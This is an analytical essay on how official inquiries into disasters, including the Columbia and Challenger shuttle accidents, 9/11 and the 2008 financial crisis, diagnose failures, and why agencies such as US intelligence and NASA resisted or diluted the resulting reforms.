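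Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck Columbia's wing during launch and opened a hole in its heat protection. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. "Many accident investigations do not go far enough," the board wrote, because they stop after identifying a technical fault and a person who made a mistake. An agency then repairs the part, replaces or retrains the person, and wrongly believes it has solved the problem.

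In the Aerospace America interview *Steven Wallace, Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, Wallace, a board member from the Federal Aviation Administration, defines the root cause as the thing you have to change so that the accident doesn't happen again. Finding one therefore requires a judgment about which changes would work, as well as evidence about what happened. Investigators who look for organizational weaknesses after a disaster will nearly always find some, but showing that those weaknesses contributed to it is harder. The board had relatively good evidence because NASA had recorded and transcribed the meetings in which managers discussed the foam and decided it did not threaten the flight.

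The board said it broadened its mandate at the outset. Wallace remembers that when members flew to the first site, they had not yet seen the need for a cultural investigation, although Gehman was already asking about root causes. Congressional committees also asked for a broad review of the shuttle program, and with their support the board traced the causes much higher up than the Rogers Commission had. It found that the program's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and it criticized Congress and the White House for failing to match NASA's funding to its ambitions.

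The board's recommendations were narrower than its diagnosis. All 29 concerned the shuttle or NASA, and the board wanted 15 of them met before the next flight. Most of the 15 dealt with foam, cameras, inspections and other physical matters. The board required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for its organizational reforms before flying, but not to complete them. At the House Committee on Science hearing *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), Chairman Sherwood Boehlert said that he and the committee's leading Democrat had suggested a similar condition to Gehman.

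Putting physical repairs before organizational ones was practical, because engineers can test a new part before launch and there is no comparable way to certify that an organization's culture has changed. But it meant that NASA could return to flight with the physical repairs done and the organizational ones mostly still at the planning stage.

### September 11: why reorganize?

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, after victims' families had campaigned for an inquiry that the Bush administration initially opposed. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, was chairman, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, was vice chairman. The commission could subpoena documents and testimony if both leaders agreed or six of the ten members voted for it, so neither party could do this alone. It subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New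 York City, but negotiated for most of its evidence.

In *Without Precedent* (2006), their memoir of the 9/11 Commission, Kean and Hamilton wrote that they had felt set up to fail because they had too little time and money, and the members were evenly split between the parties before an election. They therefore made unanimity a central aim. They hired a single staff rather than one for each party, appeared together in interviews, and had the members agree on what had happened before they argued about recommendations. The final report, published in July 2004, said that the commission's aim was not to assign individual blame.

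Reaching agreement made the 9/11 Commission's report less critical. Ernest May, a Harvard historian who helped write it, later argued in *When Government Writes History* (2005) that it treated presidents and their advisers too gently, because drafting by committee had led the writers to balance criticism with praise that was not always deserved.

The 9/11 Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, but its main proposals were structural. It recommended a national intelligence director with authority over the agencies' budgets, and a center to combine counterterrorism intelligence with joint planning. It based these proposals on cases in which nobody had been responsible for the whole problem. By early 2000 the CIA knew that the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf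 al-Hazmi, another future hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not begin looking for the two men until late August 2001.

The commission had more direct evidence for giving the intelligence agencies a stronger director. In December 1998 George Tenet, who headed the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, wrote in a memo that they were at war with al-Qaeda and should spare no resources. The commission found that the memo had little effect. Tenet controlled only a small part of the intelligence budget and could not order the other agencies to move people or money.

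Structural change also had political advantages. Republicans and Democrats could support it without deciding whether Bill Clinton or George W. Bush was more at fault, and, unlike imagination, it could be required by law. The idea was also familiar, since a joint inquiry by the congressional intelligence committees had recommended a national intelligence director in December 2002, and other panels had proposed a stronger head of intelligence long before the attacks. This helps explain why the commission chose the proposal from among so many possible remedies, though it doesn't mean the proposal was wrong.

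The commissioners then lobbied for their plan. They testified to Congress during its summer recess, and when the commission closed in August they set up a privately funded organization, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to keep lobbying. Victims' families campaigned with them, and both presidential candidates faced pressure to respond. Congress passed a reorganization in December, but it gave the director less power than the commission had wanted.

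### Posner's dissent

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, admired the 9/11 Commission's narrative but thought its recommendations did not follow from it. In *The 9/11 Report: A Dissent* (2004), he argued that a new intelligence director would not remove the reasons the agencies had failed to put the clues together. They had too much information to combine, good reasons to keep some of it secret, and a habit of hoarding it because it gave them power. He thought centralization could make matters worse by slowing the flow of analysis to the president and reducing the number of competing views. In his view, the narrative supported more modest repairs, such as better border controls and evacuation plans.

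He also objected to asking the same people to investigate an attack and propose reforms. Investigators who already think the structure is unsound will tend to blame it for the failure. He thought the wish for unanimity makes this worse because it discourages dissent that might expose a weak argument.

Posner is right about the hijackers in California, because the CIA could have told the FBI about them without any change in who ran US intelligence. That case supports a clearer duty to share information more than it supports a new director. Tenet's memo is harder for him to dismiss because it concerns exactly the authority that the commission wanted to strengthen. But the fact that one memo was ignored does not show that a director with more power would have used that power well. The commission had good evidence that coordination had failed, but much less that its proposed structure would fix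 the problem.

### The financial crisis: a law before the findings

Congress separated investigation from reform in the next major inquiry, though not because of Posner. In May 2009 it created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and gave it 22 topics to examine on the causes of the crash, but did not ask for policy recommendations. The Treasury published its plan for financial reform in June, before congressional leaders had appointed the commission's members. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main legislative response, on July 21, 2010, about six months before the commission reported on January 27, 2011.

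Lawmakers acted on their own before the commission had produced its diagnosis. Congress had set the report's deadline for December 2010, so even a report delivered on time would have come too late to guide them.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses. It could issue subpoenas, but each one needed the support of at least one Republican appointee. Its members could not agree on what caused the 2008 financial crisis. The six Democratic appointees, led by the former California treasurer Phil Angelides, concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. They blamed weak regulation, reckless risk-taking, excessive borrowing and failures of ethics, among other things.

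Three of the Republican appointees, Bill Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, objected that this was closer to a list of everything that had gone wrong than an explanation. They pointed out that European countries with different regulations had also had housing bubbles and bank failures. Their own account had ten causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. The fourth, Peter Wallison, argued in a separate dissent that the crisis would not have happened without US government policies that encouraged risky home loans.

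The majority had tested part of Wallison's argument by comparing loans to borrowers with weak credit scores, below 660. At the end of 2008, borrowers were seriously behind on 6.2 percent of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, had bought or guaranteed, and on 28.3 percent of those that had gone into private securities. This is strong evidence that the two companies' loans were not the main source of the losses, although it doesn't rule out an effect of government policy on the wider market. Thomas, Hennessey and Holtz-Eakin also rejected Wallison's explanation as too simple.

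The members therefore agreed on more than the vote suggests. Nine of the ten thought that no single government policy explained the crisis, and both the majority and the three dissenters discussed risky mortgages, poor credit ratings and too much debt. A commission determined to be unanimous, like Kean and Hamilton's, might have based its report on these points. That report would have been more useful to politicians who wanted protection from criticism, but readers would have learned less about the disagreement over regulation.

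### Are laws passed in a crisis likely to be bad?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks this sequence is typical of financial reform. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she studied the law that Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. WorldCom revealed its fraud on June 25, 2002. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0 less than three weeks later, and President Bush signed the final law on July 30.

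Romano argued that Congress had adopted existing proposals for corporate governance without asking whether they would have prevented the scandals. Reformers had long wanted to make audit committees more independent and to limit the other services auditors could sell to their clients. She reviewed the empirical studies and found little evidence that either measure improved companies' performance or the quality of audits.

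*Regulating in the Dark* (2012) extended the argument to Dodd-Frank. Legislators act when they know least about a crisis, adopt ready-made solutions, and pass laws that are very hard to repeal once the public loses interest. The paper recommended that major financial laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them, so that lawmakers have to reconsider them with better information.

Her critics dispute both the history and the remedy. *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (Prentice and Spence, 2007) argued that she had overlooked years of debate before the scandals and read the evidence too selectively. A proposal that specialists have argued over for a decade has been examined, even if the final vote is quick. The offshore safety rule adopted after Deepwater Horizon was a ready-made proposal that did address the problem.

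In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Columbia law professor John Coffee objects to expiry dates for financial rules on political grounds. Banks lobby all the time, whereas ordinary investors are numerous, scattered and poorly organized, so investors can usually overcome the industry's opposition only after a crash. Coffee expects regulators to weaken the resulting rules as public attention fades, and an expiry date would give the industry another chance to remove them when few people are watching.

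Romano and Coffee agree that the opportunity for reform is short, but Romano worries about bad rules surviving and Coffee about good rules being lost. Which danger is greater probably varies by rule. Scheduling a public review of a rule, without making the rule expire automatically, would partly address both concerns, although Congress could ignore the review.

### When do commissions get results?

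In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the political scientist Amy Zegart challenged the common assumption that governments appoint commissions to avoid acting. She argued that a president may use a commission to build public support for a policy, to obtain information and new ideas, or to broker agreement among politicians and interest groups. The purpose affects what counts as success. Technical experts may give good advice that nobody hears about, while senior politicians may add few new facts but produce a deal.

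In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama studied about fifty US national security commissions since 1981. He found that commissions were more likely to bring about reform when the government created them in response to a crisis, when they had a narrow mandate, and when the executive branch rather than Congress appointed them. Tama attributes much of their influence to political credibility, because politicians find it harder to dismiss a proposal as partisan when respected members of both parties agree on it.

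The 9/11 Commission succeeded despite two of these disadvantages, a very broad mandate and a congressional origin. Its unanimity and the approaching election helped. The financial crisis commission had the same disadvantages but was not unanimous. Tama's comparison can't isolate the effect of a commission's design, because presidents may give narrow mandates to panels whose advice they already expect to follow. He also measures success by whether the government adopted the proposals, so a commission could score very well with a reform that made the next danger no easier to notice.

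Birkland is more pessimistic about what commissions learn. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that many post-disaster reports are "fantasy documents." Officials produce them to prove that somebody has done something, and people generally ignore them after publication. The term adapts the sociologist Lee Clarke's name for disaster plans that serve mainly to reassure the public.

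Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts the usual responses to disasters into five patterns. In the first, a government changes policy without investigating, as Birkland says Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act, a surveillance and law enforcement statute, weeks after September 11. In the second, it publishes a plainly incomplete investigation. In the third, it investigates properly but adopts unrelated changes. Birkland's example is the Department of Homeland Security, which the government established two days before it created the 9/11 Commission. In the fourth, it investigates properly but changes nothing. Only in the fifth does a careful investigation lead to changes based on its findings.

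Birkland's example of real learning is the Columbia board, whose report led NASA to inspect heat shields more closely and reduce the danger from foam. These are physical repairs, but the board had given equal weight to NASA's culture. Birkland acknowledges that learning from a rare event is hard to test, which also makes it hard to say how many reports are fantasies. Officials may have ignored an accurate diagnosis or closely followed a report that fixed the wrong thing.

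## Why do agencies resist or dilute reforms?

A commission can only give advice, and the people who have to carry it out often stand to lose by it. Between 1991 and 2001, twelve unclassified studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism made 340 recommendations for changing the intelligence agencies. In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) traced each one and found that 268 of them, or 79 percent, had led to no action by September 11. Officials had fully carried out 35, partly carried out 30, and acted on another 7 to an extent she could not establish. Her book notes that the 35 included several minor requests to keep studying a problem. In a blog post, *9/11* (2007), she said that most of the 35 were of this kind.

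### How Zegart counted

Zegart began with fourteen studies listed by the congressional inquiry into the attacks. She dropped seven because they were classified, came out too late or dealt with agencies outside her subject, and added five found through interviews and a directory of advisory bodies. The final twelve came from six commissions, three think tanks and three government reviews. For each recommendation, she asked at least two people who had worked on the studies or in the affected agencies what became of it. When her sources disagreed, she recorded the more favorable answer.

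This method lets Zegart judge the agencies by what people were saying before the attacks. About 84 percent of the recommendations concerned four problems: personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, and recruiting spies. The official inquiries after September 11 criticized the same weaknesses, and Zegart cites this overlap to answer the charge of hindsight. The overlap is good evidence that officials knew they had problems, but "coordination," like "communications" in the emergency responders' reports, is so broad that it would fit almost any failure.

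Some recommendations came too late for anyone to act on them, but this makes little difference to the result. Of the 340 recommendations, 59 came from studies published in 1999 or later. Even if none of those 59 was acted on, 74 percent of the older ones would still have led to no action.

A more serious problem is that the catalogue gives all 340 recommendations the same weight, even though some repeat or contradict one another. For example, nine of the studies recommended putting more effort into human intelligence and one recommended less, so no government could have followed every recommendation.

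The catalogue also leaves out changes that none of the twelve studies had recommended. The CIA set up a unit to track Osama bin Laden in 1996, exchanged senior counterterrorism officials with the FBI and built closer ties with foreign intelligence services. Direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s. The agencies therefore changed more than the 79 percent figure suggests, because it measures only how often written advice led to no action.

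The figure also doesn't show who was responsible. Some of the recommendations needed a new law, so "no action" can mean either that an agency refused or that Congress never voted. And 54 of the 340 recommendations came from the FBI's own 1998 strategic plan rather than from outsiders.

### Organizations, interests and divided government

Zegart attributes the failure to the nature of organizations, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of American government.

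Change is hard for organizations even when nobody opposes it. Leaders have limited time and information, staff become attached to familiar routines, and specialized units lose track of one another's work. In the summer of 2001, FBI offices in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York were each pursuing a lead connected to the September 11 plot, and none of the agents knew about the other two cases.

Companies have these problems too, but competitors replace the ones that fail to adapt. Of the 5.5 million US businesses the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31 percent no longer existed four years later. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. Government managers also have less freedom to hire, fire and move money, and agency leaders leave sooner. According to *Implementing Change* (Zegart 2011), corporate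 chief executives stayed an average of seven years, while CIA directors after September 11 averaged two.

Self-interest explains why outsiders seldom force agencies to change. Presidents want agencies that work well, but they have little time, and elections don't depend on how the CIA manages its personnel. Members of Congress gain little at home from repairing an intelligence agency, and a more centralized system might give fewer committees something to oversee. Agency officials compete for money and authority, so they tend to see a rival's gain as their own loss. The whole system can therefore work badly for the country even when each of these people acts sensibly.

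Because power in Washington is divided, opponents also have many chances to stop a reform. A bill must pass several committees and both houses of Congress, and the president can veto it. If opponents can't block a new agency, they can often bargain for changes that weaken it. Zegart first made this argument in *Flawed by Design* (1999), building on work by the political scientist Terry Moe, who wrote that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective."

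Her main example is the CIA. When Congress debated the agency's creation after the Second World War, the Departments of State, Justice, War and Navy worked together to deny it real power to coordinate their intelligence work. The National Security Act of 1947 created the position that George Tenet still held in the 1990s, which carried responsibility for coordination but little power outside the CIA. The act also barred the agency from police work and internal security. The FBI had lobbied hard for that restriction to protect its territory, but there was also a good reason for it, since many people feared creating an American secret police.

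Zegart's theory fits the history well, but she has little to compare it with. She had planned to study which foreign policy agencies adapted best to the end of the Cold War, but gave up partly because the officials and experts she asked said none had done particularly well. Without a successful case for comparison, it is hard to tell which of her three causes matters most, or whether an agency could overcome all of them.

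### What resistance looks like

Open opposition can work for an agency with powerful allies. In 1992 the chairmen of the House and Senate intelligence committees proposed bills to create a strong national intelligence director. The defense secretary, Dick Cheney, controlled most of the intelligence budget and would have lost some of that control. He wrote to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that the bills could reduce intelligence support for commanders in the field, and he threatened to recommend a veto. The bills failed. Few legislators wanted to argue with the military about what soldiers needed in battle, and the Pentagon used the same argument against reform in 1996 and 2004. An account by CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces the idea of a central intelligence director back to 1955 and lists prominent advocates whose proposals failed in 1976, 1985 and 2002.

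Delay lets opponents block a reform without voting against it. In 1996, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the intelligence committee to put off its reform bill for a year. Unpassed bills die when a Congress ends, so supporters would have had to start again after the election. Arlen Specter, the intelligence committee's chairman, refused, and the Armed Services Committee then removed the bill's strongest provisions.

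The reforms that survived were easy to comply with in name only. The 1996 law created four senior posts to help the director manage the intelligence agencies, but by 2004 presidents had filled only two of them. Zegart blames resistance in both the White House and the CIA. In the late 1990s, Tenet announced that intelligence officers had to spend time at another agency before promotion to senior rank. Every agency, including his own, ignored the requirement, and when agencies did lend people, they often sent mediocre ones. A manager who lends out a good analyst loses that person's work immediately, while another agency gets most of the benefit, so it is easier to comply by sending someone the office can spare.

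An agency can also create a new office and then deny it resources. The CIA's bin Laden unit began with about a dozen people, mostly junior, and nobody from the agency's clandestine service wanted to run it. On the morning of September 11, only five analysts were working full-time on al-Qaeda. NASA's safety staff had a related problem after Challenger, because the programs they were supposed to check also funded them. Withholding resources protects the budgets and careers of established units and leaves little evidence of a decision to resist. But the CIA may also have been short of resources. Congress and the president cut intelligence budgets every year from 1991 to 1996, and the CIA lost about a quarter of its workforce. Showing that managers were resisting would require knowing what they chose to fund instead.

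Officials can also wait out a reform. Robert Gates, who became CIA director in 1991, appointed fourteen task forces on reform. One recommended better ways to warn of attacks, but those improvements did not last. Career officials know that a director will probably leave before they do, so learning a new system may be wasted effort. Companies can make the same calculation about regulators, as Coffee expected banks to do after 2008.

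Some reforms fail because an agency lacks the ability to carry them out, not because it resists them. Robert Mueller, who took over the FBI a week before the September 11 attacks, had strong support from Congress and the White House to modernize its computers. More than three years later, he had to tell Congress that a $170 million system for electronic case files did not work. The Justice Department's review found that the bureau lacked the skills and procedures to manage such a project, a problem that stronger orders would not have fixed.

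### The case for saying no

The political scientist Richard Betts gave the classic argument for doubting reformers in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that no reorganization can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct warnings. The usual remedies, such as merging agencies, assuming the worst or appointing a devil's advocate, tend to replace one kind of error with another, and some take more time than leaders have.

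A rule that corrects one mistake can make the opposite mistake more likely. In 1973, analysts failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel largely because they trusted finished analysis over raw reports that contradicted it. A Senate committee thought that US officials misjudged the Cyprus crisis the next year partly because they paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis.

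The Israeli case also shows how a false alarm can weaken a later warning. Israel's military command had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. When nothing happened in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his intelligence officers, and in October he could not persuade them. But an analyst who avoids false alarms may be useless. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who dismissed every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950. The researcher boasted that he had been wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96 percent, but he had missed both world wars.

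Reformers in Israel proposed several new arrangements after the 1973 war, including a central unit to evaluate intelligence and more independence for civilian analysts. Betts pointed out that the United States already had an equivalent of each, or had tried one, and American intelligence had also failed to foresee the attack that started the war. Such changes clearly don't guarantee that an agency will foresee an attack, though they may still have been useful to Israel.

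Even an honest agency can miss a threat because of how it divides its work. Zegart describes an example by the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, in which nine analysts in three bureaus of three each watch one type of terrorist group in one region. A bureau chief reports concern if at least two of the bureau's analysts are worried, and the director warns the president if at least two bureaus report concern.

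| Is the analyst worried? | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda affiliates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iranian affiliates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other groups | Yes | No | No |

If each bureau covers a region, only the bureau for Region A reports concern, and the president gets no warning. If each bureau covers a type of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus both report concern, and the president gets a warning. The analysts have the same information in both cases. But swapping the rows and columns reverses the result, so neither structure is always better. The director could avoid the problem by reading all nine reports, but a real agency produces too many for one person to read. When Betts worked at the National Security Council, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his own job.

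Many inconvenient rules serve a purpose. In 1995 the CIA began requiring officers to get approval from headquarters before recruiting an informant suspected of human rights abuses. Of the twelve studies Zegart catalogued, two recommended abolishing the rule and two others wanted the CIA to review it, but it stayed in force until after September 11. Zegart counts this as a failure to adapt. The rule probably discouraged officers from recruiting people inside terrorist groups, but it also made the government less likely to pay torturers. *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of a later book by Betts, lists other trade-offs, such as accuracy against speed and central control against a variety of views.

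### Did the agencies need to reorganize?

Joshua Rovner and Austin Long raised this kind of doubt about Zegart's article *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005). In their exchange with her, published in International Security as *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), they argued that she had assumed, without justification, that a new threat required a new organization, and that she preferred centralization whatever the circumstances. They also denied that September 11 was an intelligence failure. In their view, the agencies had given accurate warning of the terrorist threat and good warning of the coming attacks, so the failure was the whole nation's.

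Zegart's own evidence supports part of this last objection, because it shows that the agencies had recognized the general danger. CIA directors named terrorism as a significant danger in every public threat assessment from 1994 to 2001, and in February 2001 Tenet called it the greatest threat to national security. Rovner and Long are less convincing about the attacks themselves. The CIA had long known about the visa of Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, but did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001. Warning the president about terrorism in general did not get al-Mihdhar's name to the officials who could keep him out.

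In *Spying Blind*, Zegart argues that agencies may need to reorganize even if they have changed, because change counts as adaptation only if it is enough to keep up with the threat. This definition risks circularity, since any amount of change will look like too little after a successful attack. She avoids the problem by judging the agencies against recommendations made before the attacks. But this works only if the commissions were right about what the agencies needed, which Rovner and Long dispute. Twelve panels reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence that they were right, but it is weaker evidence if they consulted the same experts and read one another's reports.

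Her preference for centralization is also open to question. The American Interest's *Intelligence as a Service Industry* (2012) argues that merging agencies would make the organization chart neater but probably would not serve the many different users of intelligence any better. A general and a diplomat, for example, may need different analysts.

Zegart agrees with Betts that even the best intelligence system will sometimes fail, but her most persuasive reply is that the American agencies were nowhere near the best in 2001. Betts shows that there is a limit to what reform can achieve, but not that the agencies had reached it. Before September 11, the CIA had no formal program to train officers to put terrorists on the watch list. Such training would have cost little and required no painful trade-off.

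A missed signal doesn't prove that a reorganized agency would have acted on it. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Zegart makes a strong case that the agencies failed to fix problems they could have fixed, but she, like the 9/11 Commission, has much less evidence that a powerful central director was the solution.

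The reason agencies resist affects how boldly reformers should act. At a talk on her book, Zegart advised reformers to seize their opportunity and resist taking the moderate course, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Spying Blind*. That makes sense if opponents will dilute any proposal, but if their objections are sound, a bold reform may do more damage than a moderate one and be harder to undo.

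### Telling obstruction from honest doubt

An official who objects to a reform out of self-interest may still be right. Cheney stood to lose authority in 1992, but commanders might still have received worse intelligence under the proposed director. Zegart says his argument had little merit. Showing that would require evidence about how quickly commanders got the intelligence they requested and whether central control had slowed it in the past.

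A sincere objection should include a testable prediction. An agency that expects a reform to slow down warnings can estimate the delay and agree to a trial in one office, with the times measured before and after. If it refuses any trial, or never collects the figures that would prove its point, it is probably protecting something other than its stated concern. The same goes for an agency that opposes a plan without suggesting another way to fix the problem.

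Opposition can persist even after reformers address the stated objection. In 1996 the House Intelligence Committee softened its reform bill to satisfy the defense establishment, but the committee that oversaw the Pentagon still insisted on removing nearly every provision that would have strengthened the intelligence director. This suggests that the real issue was control, although the opponents may have believed that even the weaker bill would harm the military.

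The most credible objections come from people who would gain from the reform and oppose it anyway, or from retired officials and outside experts with nothing at stake. Internal documents can also help show whether managers believed the risks they described to Congress: they probably did if they warned one another about the same risks in private, and probably didn't if they discussed only budgets and posts.

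Quiet noncompliance is harder to excuse than open opposition, which gives a reform's supporters a chance to answer objections or improve the reform. When an official accepts a reform but leaves its posts empty, the idea appears to have failed even though nobody has tried it. Some officials may keep quiet because they fear punishment for dissent, so a government that wants honest objections has to make it safe to raise them.

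## Did NASA notice danger sooner after Challenger?

After Challenger, NASA created the safety office that the Rogers Commission had asked for, but without the intended authority or independent funding. This is nominal compliance, in which an agency adopts a recommended office or rule in a form too weak to work. After Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that managers had treated falling insulation much as their predecessors had treated damaged booster seals. NASA then reorganized its oversight again, and a troubled test flight of a Boeing spacecraft strained the new arrangements in 2024.

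### The seals

NASA's designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. When it did and the shuttle still came home safely, engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared the two accidents, that first decision set a precedent. Engineers took later damage as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and each time the shuttle survived worse damage, they widened the range they considered normal.

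The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Feynman had compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the board thought the comparison was fair only in hindsight, because a roulette player knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's engineers judged one flight at a time, and several trouble-free launches usually followed each launch with damaged seals.

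This habit could turn a strong warning into a weak one. In January 1985, a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. After the flight, engineers found that gas had eroded the first seal in a joint and reached the backup. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because the backup had survived and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. A year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, they still had no test data. NASA had closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system the month before.

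Thirty-four people joined the conference call that evening. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, could show that the forecast was colder than anything in their experience but could not prove that the seals would fail. NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe, but its managers were now asking for proof that it was unsafe. No safety staff took part because no one had thought to call them.

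### The office that couldn't stop a launch

Congress had already tried once to separate safety from the programs. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, it made NASA set up safety offices and created an outside committee, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. But the programs funded the offices that were supposed to check them. The Rogers Commission wanted a new office that was independent of the programs and had enough staff. Its head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency.

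James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, created the safety office in July 1986, a month after the commission reported. The office promptly began studying in-flight anomalies, overtime and the shortage of spare parts. But each human spaceflight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director, so the new head of safety could make policy but had no authority over most of the people who carried it out. Safety staff also still relied on programs and centers for money.

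In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization." GAO recommended central funding for safety work, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had still not adopted it by 2003.

The funding arrangement could weaken oversight without anybody giving an improper order. Each program bought as much safety work as its budget allowed, so a program short of money could get less scrutiny just as it was looking for ways to save.

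In 1996 NASA contracted much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single company, United Space Alliance. Government staff moved from inspecting work themselves ("oversight") to reviewing the contractor's work through meetings and measurements ("insight"). NASA dropped tens of thousands of required inspections, and many experienced engineers changed jobs. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risk, but the effects took several years to appear.

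After a series of close calls, a team appointed by NASA warned in 1999 that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk, and that its safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the research organization RAND found that NASA had no truly independent safety body with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested creating one and giving it one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, but NASA had not done this when Columbia lifted off in January 2003.

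By then, the manager responsible for the shuttle's overall safety had a safety staff of one. A single division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at important safety reviews, so he was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own work. Outsiders had been telling NASA about this kind of weakness since 1986, and NASA knew about the problem for most of the time between the two accidents but did not fix it.

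### Foam

Foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank kept the propellants cold. NASA's design rules barred the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, because its heat protection was fragile. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia's heat-protection tiles, and workers had to replace more than 300. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty approving the flight if they had known this would happen. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. But the shuttle kept landing safely, and tile repair became a routine part of preparing for the next flight.

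NASA came close to disaster on its second flight after Challenger, in December 1988. Material from the nose of a booster struck Atlantis, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, said the orbiter looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun." Atlantis came back with 707 marks and a missing tile. Hot gas might have burned through where the tile was missing if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to lie beneath it.

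NASA changed the material on the booster's nose, the part that had failed, but did not deal with the wider danger from debris. Its investigators also recommended removing other sources of debris and noted that better records would make trends easier to see. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the record-keeping had not improved.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left ramp near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. This ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 missions with pictures clear enough to check, or about 10 percent. NASA had missed two of these losses until the board asked it to review its photographs.

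In October 2002 a chunk of the foam ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had given that classification to every earlier ramp loss they knew about. This time they only asked the tank project to study the cause, and they let the deadline slip until after two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's last.

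At a flight review on October 31, the tank project's manager argued that the tank was safe partly because the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong. The headquarters safety office, created after Challenger, estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would keep its foam. Its calculation included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam. It also left out three earlier losses and assumed that missions without pictures had lost nothing. The board's figure implies a chance of about 90 percent, so the office understated the risk of foam loss roughly tenfold.

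The head of the office questioned the tank project's reasoning, but the review changed only the official label, from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk." The 1986 reform had given safety officials a place at the review, but they lacked the independent analysis they needed to use it well.

### Columbia's last flight

The day after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, NASA's film of the ascent showed foam striking the orbiter. Engineers at several centers began working on the problem without waiting for instructions. Some asked the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers canceled the request and apologized to the department because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. Managers then told the team studying the damage to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures. They did not explain how, and the team had little way to prove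 the wing was damaged without pictures.

The team assessing the foam strike on Columbia had to rely on a computer model called Crater to predict the damage from a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The Boeing analysts who ran it in Houston had recently taken over the job from a more experienced group in California, a move the shuttle program had itself predicted would increase risk. The team described its analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the managers in charge of the flight heard only a three-minute discussion of its 40-minute briefing. Safety representatives attended the meetings but, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, simply listened and agreed.

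Linda Ham, who led those managers, asked to see the argument NASA had used to keep flying after the October strike. She called it "lousy" in an email, but still treated foam as a maintenance matter. She was due to manage launch preparations for the next mission, which gave her a reason to worry about delays. NASA told the astronauts that the strike was not a problem.

NASA first failed to recognize the danger. It had evidence of the foam strike within a day, but its managers had already decided what foam strikes meant, so they saw no need for pictures of the wing. This failure to collect more evidence left the engineers without what they needed to persuade anyone to act. The delay may have led to the crew's deaths, since the board described a rescue or repair that might have worked if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

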